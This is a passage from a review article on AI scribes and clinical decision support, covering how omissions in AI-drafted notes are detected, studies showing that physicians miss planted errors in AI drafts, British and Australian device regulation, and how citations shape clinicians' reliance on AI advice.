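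Most of the improvement comes from asking for a separate verdict on each fact. On the smaller set of pairs, giving an ordinary checker the list of facts raised its score from 0.57 to 0.63. Requiring a verdict on each fact in a similar list raised it to 0.79.

The software also has to flag individual missing facts rather than score a note by the share of listed facts it contains. One missing fact among about 38 hardly changes that share, so clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. At the same false-alarm rate, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while a cut-off on the share caught 7.6%. A longer list does not solve the problem, because even a good note leaves some of the facts out. A simpler method that checked about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of clean notes.

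Neither method works when a fact left out of one part of the note still appears in another. The pipeline caught none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt caught four. The remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, so Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they have not tested this.

The pipeline may also have scored well partly because the researchers built the test in a similar way, starting with a list of facts from the transcript. Fox and colleagues respond that an independently written fact-checking prompt ranked pairs of notes about as well. The team also sampled ten disagreements between the pipeline and an ordinary checker, and a physician sided with the pipeline in all ten. But that physician was an author, and no outside clinician has labelled the omissions. The pipeline's advantage was smaller with Gemini 3.1 Pro, where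 it caught 22.1% of omissions, compared with 16.5% for a single open question, both with 2.1% false alarms.

### An illustration with 1,000 notes

Suppose 15.4% of notes contain an omission, the share that Fox and colleagues verified in the census. Of 1,000 notes, 154 would then have an omission and 846 would not. Applying the rates from the companion study gives these approximate numbers:

| Result | Pipeline | Single prompt |
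|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission, caught | 38 | 57 |
| Notes with an omission, missed | 116 | 97 |
| Notes without an omission, wrongly flagged | 23 | 52 |
| Share of unflagged notes with an omission | 12.4% | 10.9% |

About 62% of the pipeline's flags would be correct, which makes them worth a clinician's time. But the absence of a flag would be little reassurance, because it would lower the chance that a note contains an omission only from 15.4% to 12.4%.

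These figures are only an illustration, because Fox and colleagues found that their thresholds do not carry over to other notes. When they ran both methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in the census, the pipeline caught 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission but flagged 22.4% of those with no verified error. The single prompt caught 85.1% and flagged 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the census's strict review rejected.

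After the researchers reset its threshold for these notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% with 5.2% false alarms. A hospital would also need to reset the threshold for its own notes, after having clinicians label a sample. The content of the pipeline's flags was more reliable than its threshold. In 34 of the 45 flagged notes with verified omissions, the flag named the same missing fact as the census, although the researchers matched them by wording and did not have a clinician confirm each match.

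### Highlighting the source

An interface can show what a draft omits by marking up the source, where the omitted facts still appear. The Traceable Text prototype by Kambhamettu and colleagues does this with *backlinks* from the source to the summary. Hovering over a passage in the medical note highlights the matching claim in the summary. Holding down a key highlights every passage that has a match, so the reader can see which passages the summary leaves out.

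Kambhamettu and colleagues did not measure whether backlinks help readers find omissions, and their participants were mostly patients. Two participants noticed passages that they wanted to understand but that the summary had not covered. For a clinician, much of the uncovered text would be greetings, repetition and detail that do not belong in the draft. Some links also pointed to only one of two relevant sentences, so the other would wrongly appear uncovered.

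The software by Bedi and colleagues highlights a source sentence only if a language model rates it as both important and probably missing from the summary. The researchers chose thresholds meant to miss no more than 15% of the omissions in a document on average. The software found 89% to 92% of omissions across five document types, but it also highlighted 29% of the lines in visit transcripts and 62% of the sentences in records of hospital stays. The hospital records had about 71 highlighted sentences per patient, so checking them all would mean rereading most of the record.

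Bedi and colleagues also had three clinicians, all co-authors, use an earlier version to review and edit summaries. The clinicians completed 75 reviews, 37 of them with highlights for omissions and unsupported sentences.

| Measure | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions found by the clinician or highlighted by the software | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions the clinician marked | 50.4% | 60.3% |
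| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The 79.0% figure includes every omission the software highlighted, even if the clinician ignored it. The increase in omissions that clinicians marked themselves could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). According to GPT-5's assessment of the edited summaries, editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points both with and without highlights. The study therefore gives no evidence that highlighting led to more complete summaries.

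False alarms may be part of the reason. GPT-5 labeled only 17.7% of the highlighted passages as true omissions. The clinicians' own marks were no more accurate, at 15.2%, so much of the difficulty may be in deciding what belongs in a summary.

### Required fields

A required-field checklist asks for the same items in every note, such as allergies, current drugs and follow-up. Because the list does not depend on the recording, it can reveal gaps that comparing the draft with the transcript would miss. For example, an empty examination field could remind the doctor to add findings they never said aloud.

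A fixed list covers only what its designers thought of. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most often left out psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms patients had reported. Required fields can't easily prevent these omissions. A "social history" field may contain the patient's occupation but omit the bereavement that brought them to the doctor.

A checklist can instead come from the consultation. In *Consultation Checklists* (2022), clinicians evaluate AI-written notes by taking a list of facts from the audio recording and marking each one as present or absent in the note. A similar method later worked for AI checkers. But this checklist is meant for evaluating note-writing software, and neither work tests one that clinicians complete before signing a note.

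### A list of possibly missing facts

A list of omissions beside the draft takes less reading than a heavily highlighted source. Lin and colleagues built OmitEHR to produce such lists for summaries of hospital stays. They used 5,000 past admissions to develop and test a model that predicts which sentences from a patient's notes a clinician would include in the summary.

For a new patient, OmitEHR scores every sentence in the notes and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one:

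possible omissions = {sentences in the top 100 whose coverage is 0}

A sentence's coverage score is 0 if the summary does not reflect it, 1 if the summary reflects it indirectly, and 2 if the summary states the same fact. Checking a summary takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten sentences ranked highest by a method that learned from past summaries, for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician judged 141 of the 250 sentences (56.4%) to be meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 71 (28.4%). When a language model scored importance instead, at least one clinician judged 83 sentences to be meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 17. Learning from past summaries therefore seems to produce a better list, but the clinicians disagreed on about half of its 141 possible omissions.

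The review did not include sentences that the summary already covered, so it cannot show how readily the clinicians would have accepted a false suggestion. Each item also came with an AI-written explanation, which may have influenced the clinicians. Lin and colleagues did not measure how many omissions the list missed, because that would have required clinicians to read about 580 sentences per patient. They also did not test whether clinicians write better summaries with the list.

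OmitEHR learns from what clinicians wrote in the past, so it will probably give low scores to facts they habitually left out, even useful ones. It can also miss lost details because it lists only sentences with a coverage of 0. If the notes give a drug and its dose but the summary names only the drug, the coverage is 1 and the missing dose does not appear on the list.

Severity labels could help a busy clinician decide what to read first, but they need testing too. A physician graded ten facts that the pipeline by Fox and colleagues had labeled critical. The physician considered all ten clinically important, but at first agreed that only one was critical, then agreed on six after considering more context. A list that labels too many facts "critical" could soon lose its value as a warning.

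An empty list is also risky, because "No omissions found" would reassure clinicians far more than the detection rates justify. The screen could instead let them open the list of facts the software checked, so a doctor who remembers discussing an allergy could see whether the software had checked for it.

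## Whether a clinician's signature is a safeguard

Automatic checkers miss many errors in AI drafts, so hospitals rely on the clinician who signs each draft to find the rest. Signing makes the clinician responsible for the record, but the record's accuracy depends on how carefully they checked the draft first, which the signature doesn't show.

### The argument for sign-off

The argument that a clinician's review makes a draft safe has four premises:

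1. The clinician reads the draft before signing it.
2. The clinician can recognise the errors in it.
3. The clinician corrects the errors they recognise.
4. The clinician keeps doing this when time is short, and as the software improves and errors become rarer.

If all of these were always true, no error would reach the record. In practice each is true some of the time, and the losses multiply. The *catch rate* is the share of errors in drafts that reviewers notice and correct:

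catch rate = share of errors in text the clinician reads × share of those recognised × share of those corrected

Suppose clinicians properly read the text containing 90% of the errors, recognise 70% of the errors they read and correct 95% of those they recognise. Although each rate seems reasonable, they would correct only about 60% of all errors, and the other 40% would enter the record.

A reviewed draft is safer than an unreviewed one if the reviewer corrects even a few errors. But colleagues who later read the note need to know how far they can trust it, and they cannot judge that just from knowing that a clinician reviewed it.

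### Evidence that review removes errors

The most striking evidence for review comes from older dictation software. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If every AI draft were checked that well, few serious errors would remain.

That may be too much to expect. Dictation errors are often wrong words that stand out, but a language model can make a mistake in a fluent sentence, where it is harder to notice. O'Kane and colleagues also give this figure without identifying the reviewers, and a typist replaying the recording may catch more errors than a doctor with another patient waiting.

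Clinicians do correct drafts from AI scribes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they made substantial changes and often revised names, drug doses and details of tests, some of which the software may have invented. The California physicians who assessed drafts of their own visits found errors that risked serious harm in about one note in twenty. Without review, those errors would have entered patients' records.

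A clinician who was in the room can also catch some errors from memory that no checker could find in the recording.

This is a strong case for keeping review. But a study of edits can count only the errors that clinicians changed. To measure the share of errors that clinicians catch, researchers need to know in advance where the errors are.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty replies

Biro and colleagues, who also audited two commercial scribes, ran such a test in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), published in npj Digital Medicine. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 simulated patient messages. They could edit each reply before "sending" it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in the four faulty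 drafts:

- One misspelled the name of a drug.
- One gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of participants agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

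Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without edits, and 65% to 75% missed each error. So between 20% and 40% must have edited the draft but left the error in, perhaps while improving the tone or adding a sentence. A hospital that counts edits as evidence of checking would count these physicians as careful reviewers.

The errors also differ in what it takes to recognise them. A doctor can miss outdated vaccine advice by not knowing the latest recommendation. Lack of knowledge is much less likely to explain why doctors missed the ketoacidosis, because primary care physicians learn its signs in training. To notice that error, they had to work out from the parent's message what might be wrong with the child. Reading the draft alone would not have been enough, since advice about a stomach virus reads well by itself.

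The results do not show whether physicians who missed errors barely read the drafts or read them and saw nothing wrong. They also do not show how the same physicians would have answered without drafts, and some might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. Twenty volunteers from one hospital system are a small sample, and people may be less careful when no real patient will receive the reply. Still, a catch rate of 25% to 35% is far too low to support the safety argument. Even if the true rate were twice as high, clinicians would still miss many errors.

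### Which drafts clinicians choose to use

In ordinary practice, clinicians can also ignore a poor draft and write their own reply. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this choice filters out errors, using 1,570 patient messages from Stanford's health system, each with its AI draft and the clinician's actual reply.

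A language model judged each draft, using up to five similar past messages and the clinicians' replies to them as a guide to local practice. It sorted errors into 59 types. Clinicians had used 132 of the drafts and discarded 1,438.

| | Used drafts | Discarded drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drafts | 132 | 1,438 |
| Errors the AI judge found | 36 | 989 |
| Errors per draft | 0.27 | 0.69 |

Drafts that clinicians used had about 60% fewer errors each, so clinicians' choices seem to filter out bad drafts. The filter worked best on visible faults. The drafts they used were less likely to answer only part of the patient's question, contain another patient's data or greet the patient by the wrong name.

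Some clinical errors were slightly more common in used drafts, including failing to direct a patient to more urgent care, departing from guidelines, and leaving out advice on when to seek help. This fits the simulation, in which most physicians missed a possible blood clot and a case of ketoacidosis.

But the largest increase, for missed escalation of care, was only 1.1 percentage points, or one or two extra drafts among 132. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Selection clearly reduced the obvious faults but did not clearly reduce these clinical ones.

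The AI judge also counted errors unreliably. In 100 messages that a physician labelled, the judge found 58% of the specific errors the physician had found, and only 44% of its own labels matched the physician's. It tended to flag too many communication problems and too few clinical reasoning problems, so it may have undercounted the errors that matter most here.

The audit covered errors in the drafts, and a clinician who used a faulty draft could have corrected it before sending. The audit therefore shows which drafts clinicians chose to start from, but not how often they caught the errors.

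### The cost of checking everything

A clinician could respond to all this by checking every line. Three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports this way in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The reports told patients with chronic diseases how well they were keeping to their treatment. Physicians normally took 15 minutes or more to write one.

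The researchers designed the screen to make checking easy. It placed each section of text beside a chart of the data described, showed where data were missing, and let the physician edit and approve everything on one page. Physicians then rated the drafts from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning equal to their usual way of working.

The drafts' scores averaged 4.86. Physicians changed about 8.3% of the content and found one minor safety concern and no critical ones. Yet they rated the time and effort saved at 4.79, which was not significantly different from 5. Zhang and colleagues call this an *accountability paradox*, in which a good draft saved no time because the physician was still responsible for every statement and felt obliged to check them all.

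The explanation is plausible, but the study offers only weak support for it. The researchers asked the three physicians to rate the time saved and did not report timed reviews. The physicians' average ratings ranged from 4.00 to 5.00 and 5.38, and the screen was unfamiliar to them. Nobody planted errors in the reports, so the study also cannot show that these apparently thorough reviews would have caught them.

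The paradox is probably a bigger problem for chart summaries than for visit notes, because clinicians can check much of a visit note from memory.

Other studies find that editing can be slow. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), editing AI replies may take physicians longer than writing their own, based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians.

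Some of this effort goes into drafts that nobody needed. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare workers in New York whose software drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of the messages received no response. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts.

Where scribes do save time, doctors may be typing less or checking less. The usual measure, minutes with the note open, does not show which. A hospital could therefore record better efficiency when its doctors are only checking notes less before signing them.

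### When errors become rare

Better software should produce drafts with fewer errors, but it may also make reviewers less attentive. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. They did not vary the share of faulty drafts, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is correct, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the errors as the software improves.

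The number of errors that reach the record depends on both:

errors remaining = errors in drafts × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an AI scribe writes 1,000 drafts containing 100 errors, and clinicians catch 60% of the errors, leaving 40. A new version halves the errors to 50, but clinicians trust it more and catch only 20%, which also leaves 40, so the final record is no safer. If they had still caught 50%, 25 errors would remain, so greater trust does not always cancel out the improvement.

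The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, the physician Rebecca Andrews describes a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein. The scribe wrongly inferred that she was vegetarian. A doctor skimming the note could easily assume the patient had said so. Long-term use of drafts may also weaken the skills a reviewer needs.

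Clinicians can learn where a particular scribe tends to go wrong, but an update can make that knowledge out of date. A test report from a health technology centre in south-west England found errors in summaries from every scribe tested, and found that suppliers' accuracy changed as they updated their software.

Patients have already found errors that got past review. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* reports examples collected by Healthwatch England, a patient advocacy body. In one, a scan showed "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, but the AI tool recorded that the patient had demyelination. These examples don't show how often review fails.

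### What official guidance asks of the reviewer

Regulators and health services mostly rely on the clinician's check as their main protection. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official English-language documents relevant to the use of AI scribes. Thirteen dealt directly with scribes or AI-written notes, and the other 61 covered related matters such as privacy, medical devices and the use of AI in public services.

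Atiku's term "drafting fiction" describes a pattern across these documents, in which AI-written text counts as provisional until a clinician approves it. Like a legal fiction, this is a convention that lets an institution assign responsibility at a definite moment, and the term does not imply deception. The danger is that a hospital may treat approval as proof of a careful check when it has given the clinician no time to make one.

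The documents use this convention for different purposes. A leaflet from the Royal Devon hospitals reassures patients that clinicians will always review the notes. Australasian guidance requires the clinician to confirm that a note is "true, accurate, and complete". Of the three, only Ontario's privacy commissioner asks for limits in the software itself, which should mark unreviewed content and prevent anyone from disclosing it until a clinician has verified it.

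Few of the scribe documents state how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should protect that time. They also do not specify whether the clinician should compare the note with memory, the transcript, the audio or the patient's account. Two doctors could therefore both comply with the guidance, one by checking the note against memory and the other by checking it against the recording, and they would probably catch very different errors.

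Atiku did all the coding alone, searched only for English documents, and did not study what hospitals actually do. Atiku also excluded advice from membership bodies such as the British Medical Association, which may give more detailed instructions. The search ended on 10 May 2026, before British regulators changed their position on scribes.

English guidance still relies on review. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders dated 29 July, keeps users responsible for reviewing and approving AI-generated information before anyone relies on it for patient care. The letter asks boards to ensure that staff receive training, to consider automation bias and to monitor risks. It does not set a minimum review time or describe what an adequate review involves.

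### Whether a scribe is a medical device

If software counts as a medical device, its manufacturer must meet legal requirements for safety and performance. If it does not, the hospital and the clinician have to do more of the work of finding its faults. Britain and Australia now set nearly the same boundary between the two categories.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, whether a product is a medical device depends on its *intended purpose*, which the manufacturer's instructions, labels and advertising establish. Diagnosing, treating and monitoring disease are medical purposes, while writing up a conversation for a clinician to review is administrative.

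The Therapeutic Goods Administration, or TGA, Australia's regulator, uses similar reasoning and many of the same examples.

| What the product does | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a visit for a clinician to review | Not a device | Not a device |
| Prompts the clinician about data that may be missing | Not a device | Not a device |
| Drafts a letter using the patient's record | Not a device | Not a device, if the software does not decide what in the record is relevant |
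| Suggests diagnoses or treatments of its own | Device | Device |
| Only summarises, but the maker claims it guides diagnosis | Device | Device |
| Saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review | Device | Device |

This is a change for Britain. According to Atiku, NHS England's guidance from April 2025 treated software that summarises as probably a medical device, and NHS Scotland expected such products to be at least Class I, the lowest-risk category. NHS England's current *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* follows the MHRA's new position. It still requires hospitals to prepare a safety case and a hazard log, and to audit notes once the scribe is in use.

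Clinician review appears in the description of every British product that is not a device. The regulator's point is that these products only do paperwork, and it does not claim that the review catches errors. The product in the last row of the table both lacks review and orders tests automatically, so the row does not show whether a scribe that filed unreviewed notes but ordered no tests would count as a device.

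Unsupported content is difficult to fit into this scheme. For the man with stomach pain, the scribe wrote "Peptic ulcer disease" although the doctor had named no diagnosis. *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (Harradine, 2026), a set of slides from July 2026, lists generating an unstated diagnosis as a device function in Australia. The MHRA, however, says that unintended outputs, including hallucinations, do not by themselves give a product a new purpose. Whether the same sentence is a regulated feature or a fault could therefore depend on whether the manufacturer meant the software to infer diagnoses.

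RACGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions* quotes an Australian government review in which users reported that scribes frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments beyond those the clinician had stated. The scribes' developers said the products only summarised notes. By July 2026, the TGA had asked suppliers for information about their scribes and was reviewing the answers.

Australia's condition on relevance is also hard to apply. Any useful summary of a long record has to leave most of it out, which requires some judgement of what is relevant. The TGA treats software as a device when it selects information to generate diagnostic or treatment suggestions. A program that selects facts but makes no suggestions seems to fit neither description.

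The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* makes the same objection to the British rules. The college argues that a summary already reflects the software's judgement of what matters, which can influence a doctor's decisions. It expects responsibility for errors to fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports similar dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who say doctors have no training in assessing these products.

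The college is right that summarising involves judgement, but registering every scribe as a Class I device might have added little protection, because British rules require outside certification only from Class IIa upwards. Even strict certification would assess the product as a whole, so a clinician would still have to check that each note had the right dose.

Both regulators expect manufacturers to reduce foreseeable risks through design before relying on warnings. A line at the bottom of the screen telling clinicians to check for errors is the weakest option under that principle. The rules also allow better ones, since a prompt about possibly missing data does not by itself make a scribe a medical device.

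### Making review more reliable

Atiku infers from gaps in official guidance that hospitals should protect time for review, but did not test this recommendation. One extra minute of checking per note would use up most of the 1.2 minutes per visit that the scribe saved at Beth Israel Lahey Health. A hospital that has already filled the saved time with more appointments cannot also use it for review.

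Extra time would help only if clinicians used it to look for errors. Some physicians in the message simulation edited a faulty draft but still missed its error, and they might have spent another minute improving the wording.

Training could make the time more useful by teaching staff which errors to expect. The census of commercial scribes suggests specific habits, such as checking every dose and deleting any physical examination from a telephone call. But general warnings that AI makes mistakes are unlikely to help with a case like the missed ketoacidosis. Clinicians might do better to read the patient's message and decide how urgent it is before opening the draft. The software could enforce this by hiding the draft until the clinician has chosen a level of urgency.

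Prompts at high-risk points would not depend on the clinician remembering the training. For a visit note, the software could require the clinician to review doses and allergies. For a reply to a patient, it could display the question "Does this patient need to be seen today?" Chen and colleagues point out that omissions such as missed escalation are difficult to catch because a busy clinician has to think beyond what the patient asked. A fixed prompt raises the question of escalation even when the software has detected nothing wrong.

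A prompt on every message may become routine, like fields that always require review. Showing it only when the patient mentions symptoms such as chest pain or breathlessness would reduce the repetition, but the software would have to identify the dangerous messages. A simple list of symptoms would be safer for this than the model that wrote the draft, because a model that misidentified ketoacidosis as a stomach bug might also fail to trigger the prompt.

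The software can also record which drafts clinicians signed within seconds and whether they opened the source. A hospital could use these records to find where review has become a formality, though opening a transcript does not prove that anyone read it. To estimate how many errors remain, someone has to compare a sample of signed notes with their sources before the recordings are deleted.

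## Citations and advice in decision support

A clinician can check a visit note against the conversation it came from, but often has no transcript to check advice against. When software recommends a drug, the clinician has to judge both the evidence and whether the drug suits the patient.

Suppose the software recommends the antibiotic doxycycline for rosacea, a condition that causes facial redness and spots, and accurately cites a guideline that recommends it. The clinician can check the citation, but following the advice could still be a mistake if the guideline is out of date or the patient is pregnant, since doctors usually avoid doxycycline in pregnancy. A link to the patient's record could reveal the pregnancy, but the clinician would still need to know why it matters.

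### Finding sources before answering

A language model can answer a medical question from what it learned in training and then add references that merely look plausible. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, the software first searches a collection of documents, then gives the model the passages it found, with instructions to answer from them.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system of this kind for dermatology, called CORA. It searches a collection of 72 European guidelines, a standard textbook and 7,936 published case reports. For each question, one language model plans the search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones. The software retrieves the 50 closest matches by similarity, and the planning model checks whether they contain enough information for an answer. If not, the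 model identifies what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds in total. Another program then ranks the results and passes the ten best passages to the model that writes the answer. That model must use only those passages and list the ones it relied on.

The AI also generates the list of sources, so the list can include a passage that did not influence the answer. Chanda and colleagues warn that an answer may not reflect the retrieved documents even when its citations look relevant.

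CORA retrieved evidence it classified as sufficient for only 2,207 of 4,855 multiple-choice questions (45.5%), and the researchers tested its accuracy only on those. Retrieval helped weaker models most, raising accuracy from 76.9% to 85.5% for Gemma 3, a small open model, but only from 92.7% to 93.0% for GPT-5. The gains were larger on questions about case reports published after the models' training ended, at 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 and 3.4 for GPT-5.

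For a strong model answering familiar questions, the main benefit of retrieval is that it gives the clinician sources to check. A hospital would also have to decide what to show clinicians when the search finds too little. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing a warning that retrieval was weak. Such a warning seems safer than presenting the answer with whatever citations the software found.

### A supported answer can still be wrong

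Whether a source supports an answer is separate from whether the answer is right. Chanda and colleagues compared the two for 192 questions. Three physicians read the passages cited for each answer and judged whether each passage contained enough information to support the answer, whether or not they agreed with it. The researchers counted an answer as supported if at least two of the three physicians found a supporting citation. The questions and their correct answers came from the same exams.

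These counts follow from the percentages they report:

| | CORA's answer was right | CORA's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed to support it | 143 | 11 |
| No citation seemed to support it | 25 | 13 |

CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a citation seemed to support its answer and 65.8% of the time when none did. But a clinician who rejected only the answers without apparent support would have accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers and rejected 25 right ones.

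A passage can seem to support a wrong answer because it covers the right disease and drug but lacks the fact that decides the question. Judging whether a passage supports an answer is hard, and the physicians' agreement about individual citations was only low to moderate.

Chanda and colleagues go further and argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. That holds only if the source and the exam's answer key are both correct. If a guideline has changed since the question was written, the new version could support an answer that is wrong according to the key.

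### Two measures of appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. Chanda and colleagues used two measures from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues (2023):

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected / all wrong first answers where the AI was right

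relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / all right first answers where the AI was wrong

Ideally both measures would be 100%. They leave out cases where the clinician and the AI were both right or both wrong, because accepting or rejecting the advice could not have changed the result.

To apply them, the researchers recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries, nearly half of whom had at least ten years' experience after training. Each physician answered 16 dermatology questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, rated every passage and decided whether to change their answer. CORA's answers came from Llama 4 Scout, an open model that a hospital could run on its own computers. The researchers did not mention in the invitation that some of these answers would be wrong.

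Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse.

In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. Physicians corrected 110 of them, so relative AI reliance was 110/171, or 64.3%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31, so relative self-reliance was 31/48, or 64.6%.

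The same figures show how other ways of using the advice would have turned out:

| Use of CORA's advice | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers kept | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ignore it | 0% | 100% | 70.8% |
| What the physicians did | 64.3% | 64.6% | 82.6% |
| Always accept it | 100% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Accept it only when right | 100% | 100% | 94.0% |

Physicians who copied every answer from CORA would have scored higher than those who judged its answers for themselves. But they would also have repeated its mistakes, even where they would have been right on their own, and could not have reached the 94.0% that good judgement could achieve. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might overlook this and conclude that its doctors should defer to the software.

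Overall accuracy also hides new errors. Physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. According to the study's figures, CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer, so bad advice cannot explain the change.

### Citations that seem to support wrong advice

The two overall rates are almost identical, and Chanda and colleagues see them as evidence that physicians were not blindly deferring to the software. The results differ when the decisions are split by whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

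| Physician's view of the citations | Wrong first answers corrected, AI right | Right first answers kept, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians saw no support for the advice, they nearly always resisted wrong advice but missed many chances to correct their own mistakes. When they saw support, they corrected 76.9% of their wrong answers but also abandoned 15 of 23 right ones (65.2%). Apparent support made them much more willing to change their minds, but not much better at telling good advice from bad.

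The drop in resistance from 92.0% to 34.8% is based on only 48 decisions. If one more physician in the smaller group had kept a right answer, the 34.8% would have been 39.1%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 17.2% to 52.6% with apparent support and 79.2% to 100% without it. They do not overlap, so chance probably does not explain the whole gap, but the true gap could be much larger or smaller.

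The figures also compare different decisions, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so confidence in their first answer may have made them both more critical of the passages and less likely to change their mind.

Every physician saw citations, so the study cannot show whether the same advice without them would have led to fewer corrections or fewer new errors. It also cannot fully separate the effect of the advice from the effect of reconsidering a question. Reconsidering alone probably did little, because physicians corrected none of the 44 answers where they and CORA were both wrong, though those may have been the hardest questions.

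Other experiments make it more plausible that visible evidence can mislead people. In one, cited by Chanda and colleagues, people trusted AI answers more when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. The participants were not experts, and the experiment measured their stated trust rather than their decisions. In another experiment, heatmaps on chest X-rays made radiologists quicker to accept the AI's diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong.

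Physicians in the dermatology study were unusually careful with citations because they had to rate every cited passage before continuing, and the screen highlighted the relevant sentences. A clinician between appointments may notice that an answer has sources without opening any of them. But physicians who had read the passages still gave up correct answers, so the danger is not limited to unread citations.

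### A copilot that shows the patient's data

CORA shows medical literature but does not use a patient's record. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, which instead makes predictions from the record. The system, which hospitals in China already use, predicts whether a patient with kidney failure will die within a year, or whether a woman carrying more than one baby will give birth early.

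The screen plots the patient's risk across all their visits. A list beside the graph ranks test results by how much each one influenced the prediction. Clicking a result adds its history to the graph. A language model writes a short summary with advice, and another view compares the patient with others.

Sixteen doctors, nurses and trainees each assessed ten real past cases, five with AICare and five with ordinary tables of the same data. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included some cases the AI had got wrong.

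| Measure | With AICare | With tables | Participants analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, from 0 to 100 | 41.6 | 47.5 | 16 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.29 | 16 |
| Correct assessments | 72.5% | 62.5% | 8 |
| Seconds per case | 118 | 113 | 12 |

The changes in workload and confidence were statistically significant, while those in accuracy and time were not. Clinicians made 40 decisions under each condition and got 29 right with AICare and 25 without it. Senior clinicians got six more right with the AI, and junior clinicians got two fewer. The sample is too small to show that the system helps senior clinicians or hinders junior ones.

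Clinicians therefore felt more confident without clear evidence that they were more accurate. The extra confidence may be harmless if it came in cases where the AI was right, but the published averages don't separate those from cases where it was wrong. The lower workload may not be due to the AI's advice. AICare replaced tables with interactive graphs, and graphs of the same test results without a prediction might have been just as easy to use.

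Zhu and colleagues also analysed screen recordings from nine senior and three junior clinicians. The seniors moved the cursor over points on the risk graph 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for the juniors. The researchers describe the seniors as challenging the AI's reasoning and the juniors as using it to organise their own. They worry that juniors may accept its output too readily. The concern is reasonable, but cursor movements cannot show whether someone doubted a prediction, and three juniors are too few to represent junior clinicians.

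The interviews give better evidence of how visible data can help. One chief physician noticed that the written advice mentioned digestive disease although the patient's record showed none. She could catch this error because the screen showed the underlying value.

Another doctor said that AICare's emphasis on sodium and the hormone PTH had "opened up my thinking", because she usually concentrated on other results. She said a difference like this would lead her to look at the literature. AICare could show her that these results had influenced its prediction, but not that they mattered medically. Participants asked for links from surprising findings to clinical guidelines, which would have put the medical evidence on the same screen as the patient's data.

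### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

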